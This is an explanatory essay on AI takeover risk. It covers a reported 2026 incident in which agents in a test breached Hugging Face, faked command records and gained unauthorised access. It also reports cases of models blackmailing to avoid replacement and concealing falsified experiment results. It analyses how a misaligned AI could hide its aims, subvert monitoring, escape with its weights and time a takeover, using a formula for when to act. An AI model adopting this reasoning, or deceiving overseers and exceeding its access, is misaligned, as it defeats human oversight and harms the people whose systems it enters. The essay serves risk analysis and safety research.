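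On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents found a way into the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker process to having high-level access across several groups of machines.

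OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May, and in late June they gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The agents started a new message board the next day.

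Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, but did not know which model was responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to one of its models on July 20, nine days after agents first broke into the servers. By then agents had also taken control of some of OpenAI's research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had found keys that earlier agents had left.

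The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can do real harm in stage 1, while they still depend on people for every machine they use. It also weakens the assumptions that separate copies of a model will stay separate and that their developer will quickly notice when they do not.

The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were apparently trying to get a passing grade, and nothing in either investigation suggests that they were seeking power over people. Their organisation was also fragile. Early on July 12, a large fraction of them stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity dropped sharply. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, so the agents could not keep the access they had gained while nobody was resisting them. OpenAI then shut down the main model and related models, although it missed one version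 until July 29.

Wijk and colleagues did not test whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, so it is unknown how they would have behaved with a more ambitious goal. The team also had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. Most of the agents' records were too long for people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse them. Its analysis contained mistakes and was often too charitable to the agents.

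The agents also tampered with their own records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, an agent appeared to run one command while secretly running another. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. But people reading the records would have seen the same false entries, and better fakes might have escaped notice.

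OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. The main model had learned to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it had sometimes been rewarded for getting round restrictions. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. This is reassuring about the products, but less so about stage 2, when AI would do much of its work inside companies, in research environments like the one that lacked these safeguards.

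There were other incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, and in September one got round internet restrictions during training, after which OpenAI paused some of its work. These cases make it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak accident. But there is no public evidence that an AI system in any of them was trying to gain lasting control over people.

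### Money and hired people

AI systems could get money by stealing it or by doing ordinary work, such as programming and trading. Both are possible in stage 1, at least on a small scale. Shulman pointed out that North Korea raises money through online theft, although it is far less capable than the United States or China. Patel objected that moving money is slow and complicated, and that banks often want to deal with a physical person.

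Shulman agreed that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He thought the money would be more useful for hiring people to do particular jobs, including criminals and honest workers who did not know who was paying them. A person who signs a lease or installs a server may have no reason to ask what it is for. Cold Takes pointed out that the authorities might also struggle to recognise the danger if people officially owned the property.

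A large secret workforce would be difficult to hide. If each of $n$ workers independently has a probability $q$ of reporting something that leads to an investigation, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each worker independently has a 1% chance of speaking up ($q = 1\%$), the chance that all of them stay quiet is 37% for 100 workers but only 0.7% for 500. Criminal groups limit this risk by dividing into small cells that know little about each other, so that one discovery exposes only a few people. AI systems could organise their workers in the same way. But a project such as a large data centre cannot be divided so easily, and its owner would have to explain where the money, chips and electricity came from.

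In stages 1 and 2, money is enough for fraud, sabotage and small hidden operations, but it is a slow way to gain hard power. Hired people would become more useful in stage 3, when AI systems could direct unskilled workers instead of recruiting experts, who are more likely to guess what they are building.

### Persuasion

AI systems can already talk to enormous numbers of people, so misaligned systems could also use persuasion in stage 1. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

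The donations make this better evidence than a survey of opinions, because people gave up something they valued. But donating is legal and socially approved, and the donor can forget about it the next day. The study does not show that AI can talk a technician into sabotage or an official into treason, which would mean overcoming fear, loyalty and the likelihood that a colleague would notice.

Shulman thought AI systems should eventually be at least as good at persuasion as effective human politicians, who have sometimes achieved remarkable results with it. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced Southern conservatives that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he passed the civil rights laws they had hoped he would prevent. An AI system might also have private information from hacked computers, which it could use to flatter, deceive or blackmail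 a particular person.

However, Shulman did not think persuasion was a "magic weapon", because people often resist it. It is also hard to use widely without attracting attention. Suppose an AI system asked 100,000 people for illegal help and one in a thousand agreed. It would gain 100 helpers, but the other 99,900 people could report it to the police. The AI would do better to study a few useful people and start with harmless requests. This makes persuasion more dangerous inside an organisation that already trusts the AI than among strangers.

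### Threats with biological weapons

Governments could respond to misbehaving AI by destroying the data centres where it runs. Shulman argued that AI systems might deter them by threatening to release a biological weapon. An AI population with such a weapon could bargain more like a nuclear power than a criminal. Shulman thought biological weapons depended less on large amounts of physical equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction.

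Shulman placed this threat after a large increase in AI's scientific ability, so it would most naturally arise in stage 2. Until laboratories could run without people, AI systems would need human helpers to do the physical work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 50,000 people and, in his view, did not achieve much with the technology of its time. Modern biotechnology is far more powerful, but turning a design into a working weapon would still require practical skill.

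The best experimental evidence about AI and practical biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices, which found that access to AI had no significant effect on the main measure of success. This is some evidence that AI could not turn beginners into capable laboratory workers. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. The participants also chose how to use the AI, whereas a misaligned system could recruit trained biologists and direct them. The trial provides little evidence about how well that would work.

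Besides having a weapon, AI systems would need governments to believe their threat. Patel asked whether governments might rather lose most of their population than hand all power to AI. Shulman replied that the choice would be less clear than that, because they could either accept certain disaster now or give in for the moment and hope that they could catch up later or that the AI would keep its promises. He also suggested that AI systems might offer protection only to people who surrendered, which would give each government a reason to give in before the others.

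In the first three stages, carrying out the threat would probably destroy the AI as well, because it would lose the workers it depended on. Such a threat can still work, since the nuclear powers in Shulman's comparison deter each other with threats that would also be suicidal. But announcing one in the early stages would be a desperate step, because governments would have reason to doubt it and to act before the AI became self-sufficient and that doubt disappeared.

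### Bargains with governments and factions

AI systems might also get protection by offering something valuable. Shulman imagined a misaligned system escaping with a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and approaching the government of a country that was behind in AI. It would offer advanced technology and a chance to catch up in return for data centres and workers. It could start with benefits that the government could check immediately, and point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

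Such an offer would be most attractive in stage 2, when the best AI systems might be far ahead of anything a lagging country could build. In stage 1, its government might do better to steal the model or wait for a similar one to become publicly available. Patel hoped that not even China or Russia would be foolish enough to help a rogue AI build robots, but added that the AI could pretend to be a human group. Shulman was less confident that they would refuse, especially if the great powers already distrusted each other and feared falling behind.

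A government that agreed to host the AI would still have a lot of control over it. The government would own the land and the power lines, and it could take the technology and then switch off the servers. The AI could try to protect itself by becoming indispensable or by keeping copies elsewhere. Cold Takes described a later stage in which AI systems had a headquarters with enough allies and destructive power to make people reluctant to attack it, just as they are to attack many fairly small countries today. Such deterrence is plausible once the headquarters exists, but the dangerous period for the AI would come earlier, while the government could still change its mind.

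Shulman supported the idea with the example of the Spanish conquest of Mexico, crediting the comparison to an OpenAI employee. The Spanish were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone, but they won local battles with better weapons, and these victories attracted groups who resented Aztec rule. Most of the fighters who brought down the empire were local, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Patel mentioned a similar pattern in India, where the East India Company sided with some kingdoms against others.

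The comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico plausibly explains how people might carry out much of an AI takeover while pursuing their own interests. But the Spanish had soldiers, ships and a home country that their enemies could not reach. AI systems in stage 1 or 2 would have none of these, and their allies could cut off their electricity. Modern governments also know how the conquest ended. Disease killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico too, so it is hard to know how much the Spanish achieved through alliances and weapons.

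Shulman argued that AI systems might need fewer allies if they could make each one much stronger. He recalled that in the early battles of the Iraq wars, American forces destroyed their opponents at a ratio of about 100 to 1, largely because American weapons were better at finding and hitting targets. AI might improve targeting further and even find the hidden submarines and mobile missiles that countries rely on for nuclear deterrence. An ally that already had a modern military could use these improvements without waiting for robot factories.

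This is possible in stage 2, but it depends on several uncertain steps. Better software cannot detect a submarine if the sensors pick up no usable signal, and an attacker that finds one must still destroy it. A nuclear power that feared losing its deterrent might also disperse its weapons or attack first. Even if a military alliance did not lead to takeover, it could greatly increase the damage a misaligned system might do.

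### How people could fight back

Patel objected that technologically weaker forces have often beaten stronger ones. The Taliban used rifles designed decades earlier, and the Vietcong came from a much poorer society than the United States, yet both outlasted the American military. People might resist AI rule in the same way.

Shulman replied that in those wars the United States could destroy almost any fixed target but could not, within its legal and moral limits, suppress violence between individuals living among the population. He expected AI to be very good at suppressing it. Billions of smartphones already contain cameras and microphones, and AI systems could monitor what they record. An AI government that was willing to threaten each person directly could stop a rebellion almost as soon as it began. He concluded that people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier.

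This argument is persuasive for stage 5, but less so for the early stages. If there were 7 million AI workers, as Epoch AI estimates, each would have to watch more than 1,100 people. Cheaper models could do most of the watching, but someone would still have to make the arrests. The American military also brought its supplies from abroad and could withdraw, whereas an AI government would depend on local equipment that rebels could sabotage. Insurgency would therefore be a danger to AI systems until stage 4, when robots could guard and repair most of what the systems needed.

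People could also destroy the data centres, and very large ones are easy to identify. AI systems could respond by spreading out, finding a government to protect them or threatening retaliation. Cold Takes suggested that they might hide a large population of AIs underground or use other people's hardware without their knowledge. But dispersal makes it harder to train and run the largest models, which need many chips working closely together. A government might hesitate to attack, even without any threat from the AI, if hospitals, banks and armies relied on the same data centres.

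Small hidden groups would be harder to eliminate. If an AI system stole $1 billion and rented chips at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, it could run about 57,000 chips for a year. That would be enough for about 57 separate installations of Shulman's future model, which needs 1,000 chips just to hold it in memory. Police could search for unusual purchases, and cloud companies could check their customers more carefully, but they might not find every installation in every country.

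Even so, the escaped copies would probably have far less computing power than the laboratories. With 1% of the hardware behind Epoch AI's estimate, they would have the equivalent of about 70,000 workers instead of 7 million. That is more than enough to cause a lot of trouble, since about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. But the laboratories would have a hundred times as many AI researchers and could run many more experiments, so the escaped copies would probably fall behind. They would also have to put some effort into earning money and avoiding the police.

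Escaped copies might make up part of the difference by stealing newer models and research. A slowdown at the laboratories would also give them more time, although governments able to enforce one could probably restrict rogue systems' chip supply too. Escaped copies could therefore plausibly cause lasting crime and disruption in stages 1 and 2, but AI at roughly human level is unlikely to take over by itself this way. Copies inside the laboratories already have the best chips, the latest research and people who want them to succeed, so a system that aimed at takeover might have little reason to leave.

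## Why a misaligned system might act early or wait

A misaligned system that stayed inside a laboratory would still have to choose when to act. If it acted early, people would probably notice, and they would control the electricity, the police and the armed forces. If it waited, people might build the machines it needed, and its attempt might succeed before anyone recognised it. But waiting would also give people more time to discover the misalignment, retrain the system or switch to another model.

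### Open conflict or hidden control

Shulman described both possibilities to Patel. In one, AI systems act openly while people still hold hard power, which would put the attempt in stages 1 to 3. With few robots, they would have to rely on hacking, hired people, threats and bargains. Shulman thought they would be most vulnerable at the beginning, when they needed large data centres that people could easily find.

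The other branch is Shulman's main scenario, in which AI systems have secretly taken over the software used to train and monitor them. This could happen in stage 2, when AI would write much of that software. People would then build robots and automated armed forces through stages 3 and 4 without suspecting anything. A government might first learn of the takeover when its army disobeyed an order. Even a country without an automated army would be in trouble, because AI systems would already be running its industrial robots.

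Patel doubted that people would be naive enough to let one AI system control all the robots. Shulman replied that dividing up the control would not help, because in this scenario AI systems had designed the robots' software and left themselves access to all of it. His reply depends on a big assumption he stated at the start: all the AI systems want a takeover and act together, including those meant to police the others. If one important system reported the rest, the takeover could fail.

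Shulman argued that the decisive loss might come early, when people could no longer stop AI systems from taking further steps towards takeover. Everything after that would seem to be going well. But in stages 2 and 3, people who discovered the problem could still cut the power and start again with older models, even though they could no longer correct the existing systems. They would gradually lose the ability to shut the systems down in stage 4, as robots took over the power stations and the armed forces, so they would need to discover the problem before some point in the robot build-out.

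### Rivalry between states

People might build those robots and armies faster if the great powers distrusted each other. Shulman thought that none of them would want AI to overthrow its government, but that each might fear being helpless against a rival with a much larger robot industry. A country one or two years ahead could delay building a dangerous robot army, but with a smaller lead, its leaders might approve one despite the risk.

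Kokotajlo made a similar argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He expects the United States and China each to worry that the other will automate AI research first and then build huge numbers of weapons and robots. Their leaders might want an agreement but suspect the other side of running self-improving AI in a secret data centre. He also pointed out that there are no norms against using superintelligence on a neighbour comparable to the strong norms against using nuclear weapons.

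A race like this would give a hidden AI system a reason to wait, because the rapid construction of automated armies would quickly raise its chance of success. But the race would also bring new models sooner, leaving each system less time before people replaced it. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the robots arrive. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months, in which case a hidden system might not have to wait through many new releases. If the first big build-out takes a few years, as in Binder's model, the risk of replacement could matter more, because AI companies now release new models every few months.

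### A simple rule for timing

Automation is the main reason to wait. Each year of it would make a system less dependent on human workers and so more likely to succeed, and people would pay for the construction. But during the delay, people might discover the system's aims. They might also change those aims through further training, perhaps without knowing that anything was wrong, or replace the system with a model that had different aims.

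These considerations can go into a simple rule, which is this reference's own simplification and not Shulman's. A misaligned system acts now if

$$p_0 > p_n \times s^n,$$

where $p_0$ is its chance of success today, $p_n$ is its chance in $n$ years, and $s$ is the probability that it gets through each year undetected and unchanged.

Suppose the system has a 5% chance now and would have a 60% chance in three years. At two different rates of yearly survival, waiting is worth

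$$0.6 \times 0.4^3 \approx 3.8\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.6^3 \approx 13\%.$$

If the system has a 40% chance of surviving each year, waiting is worth less than the 5% chance of success it has today, so it acts now. If its yearly chance of survival is 60%, it waits. The two options are equally good when that chance is about 44%.

These numbers are invented, and 5% is probably far too high for stage 1. If the chance of success were 0.1% today and still 60% in three years, the system would wait unless its chance of surviving each year was below about 12%. This suggests that serious early attempts are more likely in stages 2 and 3 than now, unless a system badly overestimates its abilities.

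A system might also act long before success was certain. If it had a 60% chance of surviving another year, waiting that year would be no better than making an attempt now with a 60% chance of success, even if the later attempt were sure to succeed. The system might therefore stop hiding before full automation. However, survival might become easier over time, because people would find it harder to replace AI systems that were running their factories and power stations. That would encourage a system to wait longer.

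Nobody knows a waiting system's chance of surviving each year, but two incidents in 2026 show that companies can be slow to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to one of its models. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed this incident, and it found the records only in August, while collecting material for METR. A system that hid its aims and did nothing suspicious would presumably be harder to find. But these incidents led both companies to look much more carefully.

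### Competition between AI generations

Shulman expected AI systems to compete over when a takeover should happen. Some would rather attempt one early than be replaced by a later generation. Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and released Opus 5.5 in September, so a model that planned to wait three years might have to outlast several successors. The next model may already exist when the public sees the current one, since AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, as Peter Wildeford pointed out in a comment quoted by thezvi.

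Replacement can change the result of the timing rule by itself. Let $d$, $r$ and $m$ be the yearly chances of detection, of retraining that changes the system's aims, and of replacement by a model with other aims. If they are independent,

$$s = (1-d)(1-r)(1-m).$$

With $d = 20\%$ and $r = 10\%$, the system in the earlier example has a yearly survival of about 40% if its chance of replacement is 45%, so it acts now. If the chance of replacement is 17%, yearly survival rises to about 60% and the system waits.

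But a newer model may have the same aims. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, wrote that she expected companies to keep training large models over many years, with no real line between using the current model and training the next. A misaligned system would lose little when its successor arrived if its aims carried over, but it might see the successor as a rival if those aims were an accident of one training run. In stage 2, AI systems would do most of the research on their own successors, and a system that could not tell what its successor would want might prefer progress to slow down.

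Very few distinct systems might be competing. Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three leading models, so that about ten "minds" would make almost all the important decisions. A group this small might find it easier to agree on a plan, but its least patient member could still spoil the plan by acting early. If each of ten systems had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it was time to act, the chance that at least one acted too soon would be 65%.

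An attempt like that would probably fail and put people on alert, which would make waiting more dangerous for any other misaligned systems. Some might rush to act before security improved. Others might expose the plot to gain people's trust or to keep a rival from winning. The first open attempt could therefore come from an overconfident system and be poor evidence of what a more patient one could do.

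### Cooperation, failure and uncertainty

The rule assumes that the system will attempt a takeover at some point, and that it loses nothing if it fails. In reality it could also go on cooperating with people. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, a failed one $f$, and lasting cooperation $c$. An attempt with a chance $p$ of success is better than cooperating only if

$$p + (1-p)f > c.$$

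Suppose failure is worth nothing and cooperation is worth 10% as much as a successful takeover. The attempt with a 5% chance of success is then no longer worthwhile. In the example with 40% survival, waiting is worth only 3.8%, so the system cooperates instead. With 60% survival, waiting is worth 13%, so the system still plans a later takeover, and it would cooperate only if cooperation were worth more than that. If failure were worse than nothing, for example because people would then delete every copy with similar aims, fewer attempts would be worthwhile. But this would hardly deter a system that expected people to delete those copies anyway.

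The chance of success might also fall over time. People could develop better ways to detect dangerous aims, or newer, better-aligned models could help them guard data centres. A system that expected to have a 60% chance in three years might find that it had only 2%. It would have to estimate these probabilities without ever having attempted a takeover, and an apparent opportunity might be a test.

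A failed attempt might also make later ones harder to detect. Cotra thought that if a company caught its model trying to seize control and used training to penalise the attempt, the model would probably become more patient and calculating, leaving researchers with fewer warning signs. A drop in obvious misbehaviour after retraining could mean that the model's aims had improved, or only that it had kept its old aims and learned when not to act on them.

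### Whether AI systems have long-term aims

The timing rule applies only to a system that cares about what happens years after its current task. Cotra's essay is one of the most detailed arguments that training could produce such a system. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many different difficult tasks. Alex becomes a creative planner and understands how its own training works. While people are in control, it gets the most reward by appearing safe. Later, many copies of Alex take over scientific research, and people understand less of what the copies do. Seizing control might then be the best way for Alex to get what it wants, whether that is reward or something else.

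Cotra thought a takeover by misaligned AI was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this kind of training eventually produced AI able to advance science by itself, and the companies took only basic precautions against takeover. She did not claim that the first and last assumptions were true, but chose them to show what might happen without further safety measures. Even under these assumptions, it is uncertain whether a model that learned to get good ratings on individual tasks would develop plans lasting for years.

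In some tests, models have taken drastic action to avoid being replaced. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes how researchers put 16 models into fictional companies and gave them access to emails, where they found threats to replace them or conflicts with their assigned goals. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. This resembles a decision to act early, but the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, and it learned of the threat during the test, so it did not have to keep a plan secret for years.

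Several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test, although Anthropic cautioned that knowing about the test could have affected their behaviour. In a 2026 follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs of one research scenario and concealed it in 11. In one run, it changed files to make an experiment appear to work without making the change that researchers had asked for. According to the study, 20 runs of scenarios chosen to find failures cannot support a general safety ranking. Still, the result shows that some current models will act secretly against instructions, which a long-term plot would also require.

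The incidents on real computers are consistent with much narrower aims. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during tests by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

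People have disagreed about how much these incidents reveal about the models' aims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents came from misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back. Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they were willing to do harm once there. That willingness is an alignment problem even if the models had no plans beyond the test.

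After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such intrusions were rare in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about hidden aims, because a system that was waiting to act might never have broken into anything, and because one version of Claude was checking the behaviour of others.

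### Findings on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

The newest published results are better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its authority or take hard-to-reverse actions. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that the tests still had limits.

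Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. But it also reported that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That is a danger when people misuse the model, but it does not suggest that the model has aims of its own.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is a serious failing in a model that can act on computers for long periods, but it does not show that the model was seeking power or waiting for a chance to take it. A model might also exceed its authority simply to finish a task.

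Anthropic's low rating for Opus 5.5 relies on a broader argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). There the company called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. It based this on experience with earlier models, the way it had trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent, but one mistake could weaken several of them. For example, if models often recognised tests, both the new results and the experience with earlier models would be less reliable.

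Anthropic listed this possibility among its limitations, along with the chance that models' tendencies could change suddenly as they grew. It was also less confident that it could stop a misaligned model than that it didn't have one. If its models did have pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low risk estimate therefore depends mostly on the models not having dangerous aims.

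In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low, saying that the cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. METR has reviewed the August argument from outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described the review as relatively lightweight and based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

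None of this public evidence shows that a current model has a plan lasting years. The failures look more like models persisting too much with assigned tasks, sometimes with deception. Deliberate waiting therefore probably doesn't explain why models behave well in stage 1, but the evidence is a weaker guide to stage 2, when models would be more capable and people would check less of their work.

### The difficulty of plotting under evaluation

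Even a system with long-term aims would struggle to hide them, because it would work under conditions that human revolutionaries have never faced. Shulman called the position of AI plotters "astonishingly difficult", because they would have to perform well whenever people might evaluate their work. If people asked for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, for instance, the plotters would have to supply one that looked very good. Training would also reward a system for revealing evidence of the conspiracy.

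A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plotting system faces 2,000 independent test situations and gives itself away in one out of every 1,000. Its chance of passing them all is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 14\%.$$

If it slipped only once in 10,000 situations, its chance of passing the same tests would rise to about 82%, so passing would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. Real tests are less independent than this calculation assumes, and researchers might mistake a slip for an ordinary error. But the calculation supports Shulman's hope that people could catch early, clumsy plotters, and also suggests that the same tests would miss more capable ones.

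There is already evidence on both sides. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, citing the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even for research. It also argued that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable on complex tasks to undermine the tests, an argument that weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the models recognized at significant rates that they were being tested. But when Mythos 5 acted recklessly, studies of its internal workings indicated that it knew its actions were transgressive. Researchers can therefore detect some of what a model knows about its own misconduct, which Shulman thought people would need to do to expose a plot.

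Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five, depending on the day. One reason he did not put it higher was that the first systems able to help with alignment research might not have developed hostile aims. Even if they had, people might still get enough research out of them, under close control, to solve the remaining problems before the systems could break free. His main worry was that people would have very little time to find and correct some dangerous tendencies, because these might appear only near human-level ability, when an intelligence explosion could already be under way.

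## At which stage the risk of losing control is greatest

If some dangerous tendencies appear only near human-level ability, as Shulman feared, the riskiest time may be stage 2, when AI does most AI research. Other researchers expect more danger from systems far beyond human ability, or from a slow handover in which no AI system ever seizes power. Sceptics expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Some of these views are about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to.

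### Control, harm and recovery

People lose control of AI systems when ordinary measures, such as retraining a model or withdrawing its access, stop working. They lose the chance to recover when drastic measures, such as cutting the power to every large data centre, would also fail. Harm can come before, between or after these two moments.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had arguably lost control of its test by July 8, when the agents started their new message board. The harm began three days later, when agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Throughout, people could still have regained control by switching off the machines.

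In Shulman's hidden takeover, people would lose control in stage 2 and could regain it until some point in stage 4, but they might see no harm until after that. Years might separate these events. In a luckier order, an AI system might cause a serious accident while people could still replace it, and the accident would warn them.

### Automated AI research

Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research would weaken human oversight while making AI more capable. People who no longer did the research would have fewer chances to notice problems and would slowly lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems could do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent models have been harder to oversee than older ones. A misaligned system that escaped notice could also corrupt the training of its successors, so one mistake might affect every later model.

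The number of AIs doing research could grow much faster than the number of people checking them. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, efficiency improvements at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. They say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If 100 employees checked the work of 10,000 AIs, each employee would have 100 AIs to check at first and 10,000 after such an expansion.

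Shulman's hidden takeover could also start in this stage. AI systems could disable all the safeguards at once by subverting the software that people use to check them.

This view depends on AI research speeding up a lot, which requires each increase in research effort to produce enough further progress. Christiano told Patel that he was about 50-50 on whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. He put the probability of the very fast, software-driven progress that Shulman described at 20% to 30%, and guessed that Shulman would put it at about 60%. Christiano's estimate was lower partly because he thought people and AI might complement each other for longer, which would make the acceleration more gradual.

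Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it did so in general, which would give people more time to respond. They add that even generally superhuman systems might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators before they could transform the physical world. These are good reasons to doubt that a catastrophe would follow within months, but weaker reasons to doubt that people could lose control of an AI system inside a laboratory, where it would not need a factory or a permit.

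### Mild superintelligence

A similar argument puts the greatest risk slightly later, when AI is mildly or moderately better than the best human experts. It is based on the "safety tax", the extra work needed to make a system safe. The tax is fairly low for weak systems, because people can check what they do. It might also be low for very advanced systems, if trustworthy AI systems were already doing most of the safety research. The tax would be highest in between, because the newest systems would be too capable for people to check and the AI systems that people trusted might not be good enough to help.

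Fast progress makes the tax harder to pay. Suppose that making the next generation safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. If that generation arrives in two years, a company needs 500 researchers. If it arrives in two months, the company needs

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1/6} = 6{,}000.$$

Dividing the work among so many people might not be possible. Capability research also gets better feedback than safety research. A benchmark can quickly show whether a model has improved at programming, but no comparable test shows how the model would behave if it had a real chance to seize power.

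In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, treats a series of AI systems that build their own successors as one continuous process. He thinks misalignment is very unlikely to stay exactly constant throughout, so it would either grow or shrink. If it grew by 10% with each generation, it would be 2.6 times as bad after ten generations, and if it shrank by 10%, it would fall to about a third. These percentages are invented, and Barak acknowledges that a single number is a simplification. He is optimistic that people can make misalignment shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

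Nobody has measured the safety tax, so how it changes with capability is mostly a guess. It might keep rising, in which case much more advanced systems would be the most dangerous. AI could also be far above human ability in some fields and below it in others, so there might be no single period of mild superintelligence.

If an intelligence explosion took AI from human level to far beyond it within a year or so, mild superintelligence would arrive during the automation of AI research. The two views would then place the greatest risk in almost the same months. They would lead to different advice mainly if AI took over the research but progress stayed fairly slow.

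### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people. Some human influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Much of it exists simply because companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments need people to pay taxes. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

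AI could weaken these ties one decision at a time. A company that kept people in charge of purchasing and investment might lose to a rival that let AI decide faster. Employers would also find AI attractive because they would not have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. People and companies would invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, making human workers even less competitive. A government that got most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

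Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws would increase their profits. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the same companies would be lobbying it.

People could become richer while losing control of the economy. Suppose total output grew 20-fold while the share that people controlled fell from 100% to 10%. Their income would double, but AI systems would direct the other 90% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy. If the things people needed then tripled in price, their doubled income would buy a third less than before.

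The risk of losing control would build up mainly from stage 3 onwards. In stage 2, AI could replace many office workers, but governments would still need builders, soldiers and power workers. In stage 4, they would need fewer of these people. Chan and colleagues make the related point that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs to seize power.

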